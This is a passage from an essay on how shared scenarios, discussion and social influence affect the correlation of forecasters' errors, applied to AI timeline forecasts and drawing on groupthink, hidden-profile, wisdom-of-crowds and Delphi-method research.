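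The invented workshop that narrowed five forecasters' dates from a 14-year range to a 4-year range reduced their diversity from 25.2 to 2. Whether this made the mean forecast more accurate depended on when the milestone arrived. If it arrived in 2027, the average squared error fell from 89.2 to 38, which more than offset the lost diversity, and the squared error of the mean fell from 64 to 36. If it arrived in 2040, the average squared error barely changed, from 50.2 to 51, so nothing offset the lost diversity and the squared error of the mean rose from 25 to 49.

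Greater diversity makes the average forecast more accurate only if diversity rises by more than the average individual error does, so the identity is not a reason for groups to seek diversity for its own sake. If every forecaster added a random number to their forecast, diversity would rise, but the average individual error would rise by slightly more. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that correlation similarly falls when forecasters become noisier, even if the error they share is as large as before. They therefore count a lower correlation as an improvement only if the shared error shrinks and the team becomes more accurate.

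This form of the identity also depends on squaring the errors. In the 2027 version, all five forecasts were too late, so the forecasters' average error and the error of their mean forecast were both 8 years. Averaging reduced the squared error only because squaring penalises the one 16-year miss so heavily. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives versions of the identity for many other error measures, and Aitchison and colleagues use this result for the logarithmic scores common in forecasting tournaments.

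Barron and colleagues use the same arithmetic to estimate error correlation. Spread reflects only the errors that forecasters do not share, while the error of the mean mostly reflects the errors they do share. If a survey publishes the number of forecasters, their spread and their mean, a researcher can estimate roughly how correlated the errors were once enough outcomes are known, without seeing individual forecasts. The spread alone is not enough, because it can narrow both when forecasters have good reason to be more certain and when they all rely on the same public signal.

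### When the scenario corrects a shared bias

In the model so far, forecasters start out independent, but AI forecasters already share many sources. So suppose every private signal is too late by 1 unit, where a unit is the typical size of a private signal's random error. The scenario has no such bias, but the forecasters don't know this and still split their weight equally between the two.

Before the forecasters read the scenario, the squared error of the mean is 1 from the bias plus 0.05 from the random errors, or 1.05. Reading it halves the bias, which cuts the bias's contribution to a quarter, so the squared error falls to 0.25 from the bias plus 0.2625 from the other errors, or about 0.51. The scenario adds an error that all the forecasters share, but it removes more error than it adds. With the other numbers unchanged, the average improves whenever the original bias is larger than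 about 0.53 units.

The result is similar if the shared mistake varies from question to question, making everyone too early on some and too late on others. Such a mistake makes the forecasters' errors correlated even before the exercise. If that correlation was already above about 0.22, a scenario as precise as one private signal improves the average, provided that the scenario's own error is unrelated to the one the forecasters share. At a correlation of 0.22, the average of twenty forecasters is less accurate than the average of four independent ones. If the AI forecasting community is already that uniform, a new scenario is less worrying, and perhaps welcome. The exercise still makes errors more correlated, even when it improves the average.

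Much depends on whether the scenario's writers share their readers' bias. If they do, the bias stays at 1 unit, and the squared error of the mean rises from 1.05 to about 1.26. The forecasters would have trouble noticing, because their spread halves and their average individual squared error falls from 2 to 1.5. Scenario writers run this risk when they borrow from forecasters. The Metaculus median in CFG's fastest scenario, for example, could not correct any mistake that Metaculus forecasters had in common.

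### Forecasters who want to agree

Nobody in the model cares what the others think, but in many jobs people do, because being wrong is less embarrassing when others are wrong too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied how this affects people's use of public signals. Their model follows John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which judges win by guessing what the other judges will choose.

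Each person in the model wants to be close to both the truth and everyone else's answer. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on being close to everyone else. A private signal helps with the first goal, but the public signal helps with both, because it is evidence about the truth and about what others will do. People therefore act as if their private signals had a precision of (1 − w)b instead of b. The further they reason about what others think that others think, the closer their answer comes to the public signal, because it is the only information they all know they share. This does not require anyone to be irrational or a conformist by temperament.

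If w is 0.5 and the two signals are equally precise, each forecaster gives the scenario two-thirds of the weight instead of half. The correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The wish to agree therefore raises the error variance of a single forecaster only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.56, but raises that of the 20 forecasters' mean much more, from 0.2625 to 0.45.

Morris and Shin's best-known conclusion was that more precise public information can make people less accurate. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this rarely happens in their model. People must care more about matching one another than about the truth (w above a half), and the ratio a/b must be less than (2w − 1)(1 − w), which is never more than an eighth. More precise public information therefore does harm only if the public signal has more than eight times the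 error variance of a private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which have far more staff and data than any single trader. He added that if the public signal is at least as precise as a private one, people are always better off with it than without it.

In a reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both points. Svensson's answer is convincing about how far each individual ends up from the truth, which was the subject of the debate, but it doesn't cover the error of the average forecast. Morris and Shin had separately considered an observer who cares only about the average, such as a central bank watching the economy as a whole. For a large group, that observer would want everyone to give the public signal very little weight. With equal precision and a w of 0.5, the 20 individuals do gain from the scenario, as Svensson argued, because their error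 variance falls from 1 to 0.56. But the error variance of their average rises ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.45.

Morris and colleagues also considered private signals that share an error, which they describe as a flawed conventional wisdom. In their example, a central bank has one source of information that contains the same flaw and another that does not. It can announce its best estimate from both sources or from the clean source alone. When the two sources are equally noisy, the estimate from both has half the error variance of the estimate from the clean source. People are still less accurate after hearing it, with an expected squared error of 0.39 against 0.35, because it repeats part of the error they already had. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the bank's flawed source contains only half as much of the flaw, in which case announcing the estimate from both sources is better.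 Scenario writers face a similar choice between advisers who know the field well and share its habits of thought, and outsiders who know less but make different mistakes. The better choice depends on how much the advisers share the field's mistakes, which is hard to know in advance.

*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) found that Morris and Shin's warning becomes considerably stronger if the central bank can act on what it knows as well as announce it. Morris and Shin also point to a further harm that their calculations leave out. If private information counts for less, people have less reason to gather it. A forecaster who expects to land near the consensus scenario anyway may not spend a week investigating chip supply, and then b falls as well.

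We don't know how strongly AI forecasters want to agree. A forecaster who answers anonymously and is scored for accuracy has little reason to, but an adviser whose minister has read *AI 2027* may have more.

### The outcome everyone shares

Forecasters' errors on yes/no questions are correlated even if their forecasts have nothing in common, because everyone is scored against the same outcome. A forecaster's error is the probability they gave minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave 60% to an event that happens has an error of −0.4. This complicates any measurement of error correlation, whether or not the forecasters shared scenarios.

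If two people know nothing and each draw their probabilities at random from between about 11% and 89%, those probabilities have a variance of 0.05. The events are like fair coin tosses, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Each person's error variance is the sum, 0.30. Because the draws are independent, the two people's errors share only the outcome, so their covariance is 0.25 and their correlation is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. By the usual formula, a hundred such people would count as 1.2 independent forecasters, even though they all draw their probabilities independently.

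Averaging still helps very little, as the formula implies. The average of a hundred random draws is close to 50%, which has an expected squared error of about 0.25, compared with 0.30 for one person. The remaining 0.25 comes from the coin rather than from shared beliefs, since even a forecaster who knew the coin was fair would do no better.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. He subtracted the outcomes, found an average error correlation of 0.77 between the models, and concluded that they function as "a single oracle with noise". The models may well share a great deal, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't establish that, since random numbers can produce a higher one. The benchmark for his questions would differ somewhat from 0.83, because the questions were not all coin tosses and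 the models were not guessing. Spiro's better evidence of a common fault is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Chance alone is unlikely to produce average errors that large across 568 questions.

Correlations between the forecasts themselves leave out the shared outcome, but they can be high simply because the forecasters are accurate. Perfect forecasters would agree completely while making no errors. Broomell and Budescu mention a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine predicted how many pages it would sell each year. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.60, and some of that surely reflects their accuracy.

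A better method is to compare pairs of forecasters who shared a source with pairs who did not, using the same questions. The outcomes affect both kinds of pair equally, so they can't explain why one kind is wrong together more often. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) does this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a large research project in which volunteers forecast world events. After adjusting for question difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy, it found that people on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. People who shared only their training, which the project assigned at random, were wrong together no more often than people trained differently.

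If scenario exercises work in the same way, teaching a method of thinking might do little to correlate errors, while sharing dates and probabilities might do more. The evidence that training is harmless is stronger than the evidence about teams, because training was randomly assigned. Teams may not have been formed at random, so like-minded people could have ended up together and shared errors for that reason.

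### Chance, shared evidence and shared blind spots

Forecasters may miss in the same direction because of chance, shared evidence or a shared blind spot, and each cause calls for a different response. Suppose a group expects AI systems to do most routine accounting by 2029, but this doesn't happen until 2032.

An earthquake that stopped production at the largest chip factories would be chance in the outcome. It would surprise even forecasters who had never met, so keeping them apart would not help. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) shows that the uncertainty in a set of economic forecasts equals the forecasters' disagreement plus the variability they expect from future shocks that will affect everyone. Disagreement is therefore a poorer guide to uncertainty when the environment is unstable or the horizon is long, and both are true of most forecasts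 about advanced AI.

Or perhaps everyone relied on a measurement of AI progress that happened to be too high that year. The forecasters then share an error in their evidence, just as the scenario gave them a shared error in their model. Each forecaster was right to use the measurement, and would have done worse on average without it. Whoever combines the forecasts can remedy this by counting the measurement once instead of twenty times.

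Or perhaps all the forecasters had the same blind spot and assumed that success on tasks with checkable answers would carry over to messy office work. If every forecast contained that assumption, reweighting the forecasts would not help. Somebody would have to notice the assumption and argue against it.

A correlation coefficient looks the same in all three cases. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked about existing quantities, so future chance played no part, but the cause of the correlation was still unclear. The models could have learned from similar texts, the questions could have been misleading, or the answer key could have been wrong. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possible mistakes, too few to explain most of the shared error, but the other two explanations were not ruled out.

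A comparison group helps researchers account for chance events, such as an earthquake, because these also affect the forecasts of people who skipped the exercise. Telling shared evidence from a shared blind spot is harder. Over many unrelated questions, errors in evidence should fall on both sides of the truth, while a blind spot should produce errors in the same direction. But forecasts on questions drawn from a single scenario, like the bets on *AI 2027*, tend to be right or wrong together. If the scenario's readers expected every event too early, a researcher could not tell whether they had made reasonable use of a source that happened to be wrong or had all stopped questioning the same assumption. To separate the two, the researcher would need groups of forecasters who had worked from different scenarios, written by people who had not borrowed from one another.

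## Experiments on groupthink and social influence

People who discuss a question together usually end up closer to one another's views than they began. Psychologists have studied for half a century whether this makes their judgement worse. These psychologists have a big advantage over anyone studying AI forecasts because they already know the answers to the questions they set. Hardly any of them calculated error correlation, but several published enough data to show whether it probably rose or fell.

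### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to know how President Kennedy's very capable advisers had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which Cuban forces defeated about 1,400 exiles within three days. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that the advisers had put agreement ahead of properly appraising the plan. He saw the same failing in the commanders who left Pearl Harbor unprepared, in the decision to advance into North Korea in 1950 and in the escalation of the Vietnam War. A later edition added the Watergate cover-up. He contrasted these cases with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Many of the Bay of Pigs advisers did much better in the missile crisis, after Kennedy began skipping some meetings, bringing in outside experts and splitting the group into smaller ones.

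According to Janis, the main condition for groupthink is cohesion, meaning that members like one another and value belonging to the group. Cohesion becomes dangerous when the group is also cut off from outsiders, has members of similar background, lacks a fixed procedure for weighing options, or has a leader who promotes a favourite option. Stress increases the risk, especially if nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's.

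Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some take it upon themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers few options, searches poorly for evidence and makes no plan for failure.

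*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes two ways this pressure reduces the information a group can use: members' beliefs gradually become more alike, and group norms keep out new information that seems to contradict the shared view. The difference matters for forecasting because people can stay silent without changing their minds. The historian Arthur Schlesinger opposed the Bay of Pigs plan in a private memo and later blamed himself for saying so little in the meetings. He would presumably have given a pessimistic forecast if asked for one anonymously.

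Becker distinguishes conforming to avoid disapproval from changing one's mind because other people's answers are evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. When Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955, participants who exchanged answers anonymously conformed significantly less than those who could see one another, but they still conformed. So anonymity should remove some of the pressure to conform in a scenario exercise, but not all of the influence.

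### Which parts of the theory survived

Janis mostly picked decisions that had ended badly and then looked for symptoms of groupthink. Someone who knows that a decision failed can find complacency in the minutes of almost any meeting. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) objected that most support for the theory came from such retrospective cases. Experimenters had usually tested only parts of the model, and none had confirmed all of it.

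Laboratory evidence that cohesion causes groupthink was especially weak. In an early test, Flowers (1977) compared groups of friends with groups of strangers, and trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but friendship among members made no difference. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review by Esser (1998), also found better evidence of harm from directive leaders than from cohesion. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had found a similar pattern in historical accounts of government decisions, where poor procedures predicted groupthink but cohesion and outside threats did not.

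Baron (2005), in *So Right It's Wrong*, thought Janis was right about the symptoms of groupthink but exaggerated how special the conditions for it had to be. People censor themselves, overestimate agreement and disparage outsiders even in temporary groups of strangers. Baron suggested that it was enough for members to identify with the group, sense a prevailing view and doubt their own ability to judge the question.

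The last of these conditions describes many people at an AI scenario exercise. An official who has never trained a model has good reason to doubt their own view of when AI will automate AI research. This evidence suggests that organisers should worry more about the facilitator announcing a date before anyone else has spoken than about participants being friends. Official inquiries have blamed groupthink for intelligence failures, but the experiments provide little support for treating it as a single syndrome. The experiments also can't show whether errors became more correlated, because each group typically made only one decision and measuring correlation requires many.

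### Hidden profiles

Groups can also miss the right answer without anyone feeling pressure to agree. Stasser and Titus (1985) showed how with a task they built for the purpose, now known as a hidden profile:

1. They wrote descriptions of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. B and C had four good points and four bad ones each, so A was the best choice.
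2. They formed groups of four. In some groups, every member read everything.
3. In other groups, they divided the facts. In one version, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and each good point went to only one member. For B, each member read all four good points and only one of the bad ones.
4. Members noted their own preference, and most of those with divided facts preferred B, reasonably enough.
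5. The group then discussed the candidates and chose one. Together its members still knew everything, so they could have discovered that A was better.

When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose candidate A, compared with 18% when the facts were divided among members. Groups with divided facts talked mostly about the ones every member already knew, and those favoured the wrong candidate.

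Part of the reason is arithmetic, as Stasser and Titus later showed. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to only one member has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all four members has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴), and in a group of twelve this rises to 99%. Shared facts are therefore more likely to come up even if nobody suppresses anything. Other experiments found a second reason, that people who have already formed a preference discount facts that count against it even when someone mentions them.

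*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information by two standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared information tended to make better decisions. Whether groups met face to face or by computer made no difference.

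These numbers overstate how often discussion misleads people, because the experimenters arranged for the shared facts to point to the wrong answer. Outside the laboratory, the facts everyone knows are often a good guide, but the experiments show what happens when they aren't. A scenario exercise gives all its players the same briefing and a few hours to talk. If one player knows that a new chip factory is a year behind schedule, the group may well spend the afternoon discussing the briefing and never hear about the delay. Everyone's forecast then keeps the same mistake, which that player could have corrected.

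### Seeing other people's answers

Discussion exposes people to numbers, arguments and personalities. Other experimenters have shown participants only each other's answers, to isolate their effect. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found that seeing others' answers harmed the group, while Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that it helped. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, by Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt, covers a third arrangement, in which people answer one after another. The table's counts for that experiment come from their *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"*.

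| Experiment | Task | Sample | What people saw | Spread | Individuals | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Swiss geography and crime figures | 144 students in groups of 12 | The group's mean or all its estimates, before each of four revisions | Fell strongly | More accurate | No significant change |
| Becker, equal connections | Quantities in pictures | 520 people in groups of 40 | Their neighbours' mean, before each of two revisions | Fell 43% | Error fell 23% | Error of the mean fell 10% |
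| Becker, one central person | The same | 520 people in groups of 40 | The same, but many saw one person's answer | Fell 42% | Not reported separately | No reliable change |
| Frey and van de Rijt | Two-option questions | Eight laboratory sessions, groups of 10–14 | How earlier people had voted | Not applicable to votes | More accurate | Correct majorities fell from 179 to 160 of 200 |

None of the three reports error correlation.

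Lorenz and colleagues paid participants for accuracy on every estimate and gave them no reward for agreeing. Each student sat in a cubicle and answered the same question five times. The spread of estimates hardly changed in a control condition where students saw none of the others' answers. When students did see others' answers, their estimates converged, but the centre of the group's estimates got no significantly closer to the truth. The true value therefore ended up nearer the edge of the range, yet participants became more confident.

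Researchers then disagreed about whether to judge the accuracy of individuals or of the group. Farrell (2011) reanalysed the data in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* and found that individual estimates had improved. Rauhut (2011) agreed in *Reply to Farrell* and pointed out that this had to happen, because if the group's squared error stays the same while diversity falls, the average individual squared error must fall by the same amount. He was concerned about outsiders who consult the group, see a range of confident answers and assume that the truth lies somewhere in the middle.

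Both are right. The error the students shared stayed about the same while the differences between them shrank, so shared error made up more of what remained. Measured across many questions, their errors would almost certainly have become more correlated, even though the students had become more accurate.

Becker's results allow a rough estimate of how much error the whole group had in common. He measured errors in units of the initial spread, and the average error of the group mean fell from 0.69 to 0.62 of these units. Squaring these figures and comparing them with the squared spread puts the common share of error at about a third before anyone saw another answer and a little over half afterwards. The estimate is crude because it squares averages, but it shows that the strangers' errors had a good deal in common before any contact, presumably because people misjudge a jar of sweets in similar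 ways. It also shows that the common share grew even though contact made both the individuals and the group more accurate.

The group improved because the people whose estimates were furthest off revised them the most. Those who started near the truth tended to change theirs little, so the average shifted towards them. This pattern remained after Becker adjusted for how far each person started from their neighbours' average, though the correlation between initial error and the size of the revision fell from 0.41 to 0.25. The adjustment was needed because bad guesses also tend to be further from that average, which could have explained the larger revisions. Groups in which the pattern was stronger also improved more. Control groups, who revised without seeing anyone's answers, showed no significant change in the accuracy of their mean.

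In the second version of the experiment, Becker gave one randomly chosen person many more connections than anyone else, and the group followed that person. When the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group mean fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. Across all questions, these effects roughly cancelled out.

This may be the most useful of these results for AI forecasting. *AI 2027* has a handful of authors and a very large audience. Its readers are somewhat like people connected to one central participant, although they can also read its critics. The authors were not chosen at random, and Kokotajlo's earlier record gives some reason to expect them to make readers' forecasts more accurate. But convergence among readers wouldn't show that this had happened, because the spread of estimates fell by about as much in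 Becker's centralised groups as in those where participants were equally connected.

### Where the first answers lie

Becker thought Lorenz and colleagues had tested too few people to detect an improvement. That may be part of the explanation, but the study's questions were also unusual in a way that affects how other people's answers influence participants.

When people guess a quantity they know little about, most guess too low and a few guess far too high. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the students' mean guess was 2,644. Their geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and so gives less weight to very high guesses, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues judged the group by its geometric mean, but in one condition they showed participants the ordinary mean because it is easier to understand. The ordinary mean was usually far too high, so it pulled the low guesses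 up towards the truth and slightly reduced the group's error.

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated this process. They say that group error increased in the original experiment, which is not what Lorenz and colleagues reported. In their simulation, guesses always drift upwards when people can see the ordinary mean. The drift helps if the typical guess starts too low and harms if it starts too high, so they consider the general question of whether social influence is good or bad for crowds ill-defined. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, later developed a mathematical version in which influence helps only when the group starts out badly wrong.

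Forecasts of AI dates can be lopsided in the same way. Suppose five forecasters say 2030, 2031, 2032, 2035 and 2100. Their mean is about 2046, later than four of the five forecasts. A workshop that showed them this mean would push most of them later, which would improve their forecasts if AI turned out to be slow and worsen them otherwise. Showing them the median, 2032, would push the group in a different direction. So two exercises with the same participants and forecasts could produce opposite shared errors if one facilitator showed the mean and the other showed the median.

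Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested whether the effect of social influence depends on how first estimates are distributed. They used data on 2,885 people and 54 tasks from four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker. For each task, they measured whether the first estimates fitted a bell curve or a distribution with a long upper tail. They assumed that influence was more concentrated in any group that had interacted than in a plain average, because some members are always more persuasive or more stubborn than others. When the estimates had a long upper tail, groups were more likely to improve after interacting, and concentrated influence reduced their error. Concentrated influence increased error when the estimates followed a bell curve.

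The five AI forecasts show why. If the answer is 2033, one forecaster makes the mean about 13 years too late. Giving extra weight to a randomly chosen forecaster will probably improve it, because four of the five would move the mean earlier. But taking the median would give the same protection without any forecaster influencing the others. The result is a better argument against using the mean for lopsided forecasts than for giving one forecaster a large audience.

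### Answering in turn

Frey and van de Rijt had participants vote in sequence on questions such as which of two shapes was larger. Each participant could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option and, unlike participants in the numerical experiments, did not first give an answer of their own.

The totals in the table cover the 25 laboratory questions that most people got right on their own. On these, seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Both can happen if mistakes cluster in a few groups. Suppose ten groups of ten people make 30 mistakes in total. If each group makes three, every majority is right. If three groups make nine each and the other seven share the remaining three, the total is the same but three majorities are wrong. Mistakes that cluster by group are correlated errors, although nobody calculated a correlation here.

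Early mistakes can be hard for a group to correct. In Frey and van de Rijt's model, with an influence strength close to what they measured in the laboratory, a group answering a question that 40% of people get wrong alone can settle with either nearly everyone right or only about a fifth right, depending on who happens to vote first. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) describes their online groups of 100, in which early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared. On difficult questions, an early wrong majority was still there after 100 people had answered.

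However, when most people were wrong to begin with, social influence sometimes helped. On such questions, the online groups of 100 reached a correct majority 9% of the time when people answered alone and 30% of the time when they could see earlier votes. Smaller online groups showed no such benefit. Independence protects a group only if most of its members would have been right on their own, and we can't assume this for questions about AI's long-run effects.

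People usually encounter AI scenarios in this sequential way. Someone publishes a date, others see it before choosing their own, and newcomers then see apparent agreement in the field. An exercise that collected participants' forecasts before handing out any material would be closer to Becker's design.

### The Good Judgment Project's teams

The strongest evidence in favour of contact between forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which from 2011 entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in online teams, whose members could share information and debate their reasons. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that working in teams made forecasts more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner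 put the teams' first-year advantage at 23% in *Superforecasting* (2015).

The project warned the teams about groupthink and taught them to question one another politely but precisely. Each member still entered a personal forecast, which the project scored once the outcome was known, so a member who went along with a bad consensus got a worse score. Within months, the whole team could see who tended to be right.

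*Smart Alone, Blind Together* also used the project's data and is the only study here that measured shared mistakes directly. It found that teammates were wrong together at a slightly higher rate. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, but the two findings are compatible, and they match Becker's pattern of better forecasts with a larger share of common error.

To explain how the project's methods worked, Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separated forecasting errors into bias, lack of information and noise, meaning scatter unrelated to the event. Noise reduction consistently contributed to the gains from teams, training and the selection of top performers. Averaging forecasts already removes most of the noise, so someone who averages would gain less from teamwork than someone who relies on a single adviser, and would have to weigh that gain against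 the additional correlation between forecasters' errors.

### Which results apply to AI forecasts

These experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Individuals' answers usually improve when they see what others think, but whether the group's combined answer improves depends on who revises their answer and in which direction. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which had nearly 2,000 participants, likewise found that social influence led to herding and worse crowd performance only in some cases.

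In Becker's groups, the people who held firm tended to be right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* covers the opposite case. It defines a tricky question as one that people are likely to answer confidently and wrongly, which is different from a hard question. Groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, and most of the learning was by people who had said they were undecided. On a tricky question, confident people who won't change their answers lead everyone else toward the wrong one.

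We don't know whether long-range AI questions are tricky in this sense, and I think this uncertainty matters more than any difference in group size or layout.

Becker's participants judged jars and photographs, and people who are good at such visual estimates probably have some justified confidence. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were scored often, which taught them how far to trust their own judgment. Someone forecasting the 2030s gets no such feedback for years, and may stick to a forecast because the evidence is good or because they have announced a date in public.

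Incentives could matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In Frey and van de Rijt's small online groups, earlier votes had about a third less influence when people were paid only for their own answers than when they received a mixed reward. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports the opposite effect. Neither kind of payment resembles the incentives of an adviser whose reputation depends on sounding reasonable today about an event ten years away.

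Another difference is that participants in the numerical experiments saw answers without reasons, while the Good Judgment Project's teams could explain their reasoning. Becker describes a study by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which small groups that talked produced better estimates than large independent crowds. Participants in that study said that giving arguments had been an important part of the discussion. Scenario exercises also involve plenty of argument, but much of it starts from premises that the organisers supplied.

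Organisers could test whether Becker's mechanism holds for AI forecasting by adding questions that resolve within a year. They would record each participant's forecast before and after the exercise, then check whether those who changed their forecasts least had been the most accurate at the start. If those participants were no more accurate than the rest, there would be little reason to expect convergence on longer-range dates to bring the group closer to the truth.

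## Trials of the Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method nearly twenty years before Janis wrote about groupthink, to let experts learn from one another without meeting. The experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise over several rounds. Participants in Becker's experiments also saw one another's answers, but Delphi participants can give written reasons too, and they are usually specialists. Delphi should be more likely than other forms of contact to spread evidence without spreading pressure to agree.

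### How a Delphi works

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) names three faults of meetings that Dalkey and his colleagues wanted to avoid. The person who talks most has the most influence, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the participants' interests and does nothing to solve the problem. They also feel pressure to conform. In a Delphi, participants answer questionnaires anonymously and read a summary between rounds instead of talking. The group's forecast is a statistic, usually the median of the final answers, so nobody has to agree with it.

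Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, takes an imaginary panel through four rounds on the size of the world's population in 2000:

1. Each expert writes down an estimate, along with a rating of their own competence on the question. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range.
2. The experts see both figures, revise if they want to, and give reasons. Those with low estimates might cite birth control and rising prosperity, and those with high ones medical advances and better farming.
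3. The experts see the new figures and a summary of the reasons, and say which arguments they find unconvincing.
4. They see the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's forecast.

In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, requires only panellists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. This draws out the reasoning behind unusual forecasts, but it also lets panellists avoid some work by moving their answers towards the middle.

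RAND first used the method in the early 1950s, on a question about nuclear war. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that the country under attack was the United States, and that the panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their estimates initially ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their final estimates from 167 to 360. The estimates moved closer together even though, as Brown notes, the experts had chosen quite different sets of targets, with only the steel industry in common. No such attack took place, so the size of their errors is unknown.

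In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. By 1969, Dalkey accepted that opinions might still differ a good deal at the end, and he warned that convergence is not useful if the group converges on a wrong answer.

### Tests with known answers

In 1964, RAND ran a small experiment to find out whether panels moved towards right answers. Staff members answered twenty almanac-style questions, so RAND could check their answers. One group went through four rounds with feedback, and a control group answered twice with none. According to Brown, the feedback group reached a sharper consensus, but its estimates were no more accurate than the control group's second answers.

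Dalkey's team ran a much larger series in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses about them, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and in each of the eleven groups at least as many medians improved as worsened. But the gain in accuracy was small, and Dalkey admits that it was less dramatic than the convergence.

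Some of the gain might have come from thinking about each question twice. To check, Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback. In one group, 9 medians improved and 9 got worse, and in the other, 4 improved and 7 got worse. So a second attempt doesn't seem to help much by itself, although with twenty questions per group the test could easily have missed a small effect.

The comparisons with meetings were less convincing. When Dalkey compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion, the questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be luck. Robert Campbell found a bigger difference when he had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators for early 1966. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators and the groups using ordinary methods on 2. However, the ordinary groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator,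 so they were rather poor examples of a meeting. The indicators were also related to one another, which makes the 13 wins weaker evidence. In a 1970 study by Farquhar, the group that met in person did substantially better than the Delphi group on a complicated software estimate.

### Who changes their mind

Dalkey's most useful finding about correlated errors is about which panellists revise. If every panellist moves to the median, the median does not change, so the group agrees perfectly but its forecast is no better or worse. Across many questions, the members' errors would be perfectly correlated, because each member would make the group's error. For the median to improve, some panellists have to cross it, and more often in the right direction than in the wrong one.

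The group mean can improve more easily. Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers were usually more accurate. The group mean lies between the holdouts' average and the swingers' average. If the swingers move towards the group mean, they pull it closer to the holdouts' average, and so usually closer to the truth.

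Suppose five people forecast the year of some AI milestone. Two say 2030 and 2032 and keep those forecasts throughout. The others say 2037, 2040 and 2041, and after seeing the mean, 2036, each moves halfway towards it. The new mean is 2035. The panel can't tell whether these revisions have made the mean more accurate. If the milestone arrives in 2031, the error of the mean has fallen from 5 years to 4, but if it arrives in 2040, the error has risen from 4 years to 5.

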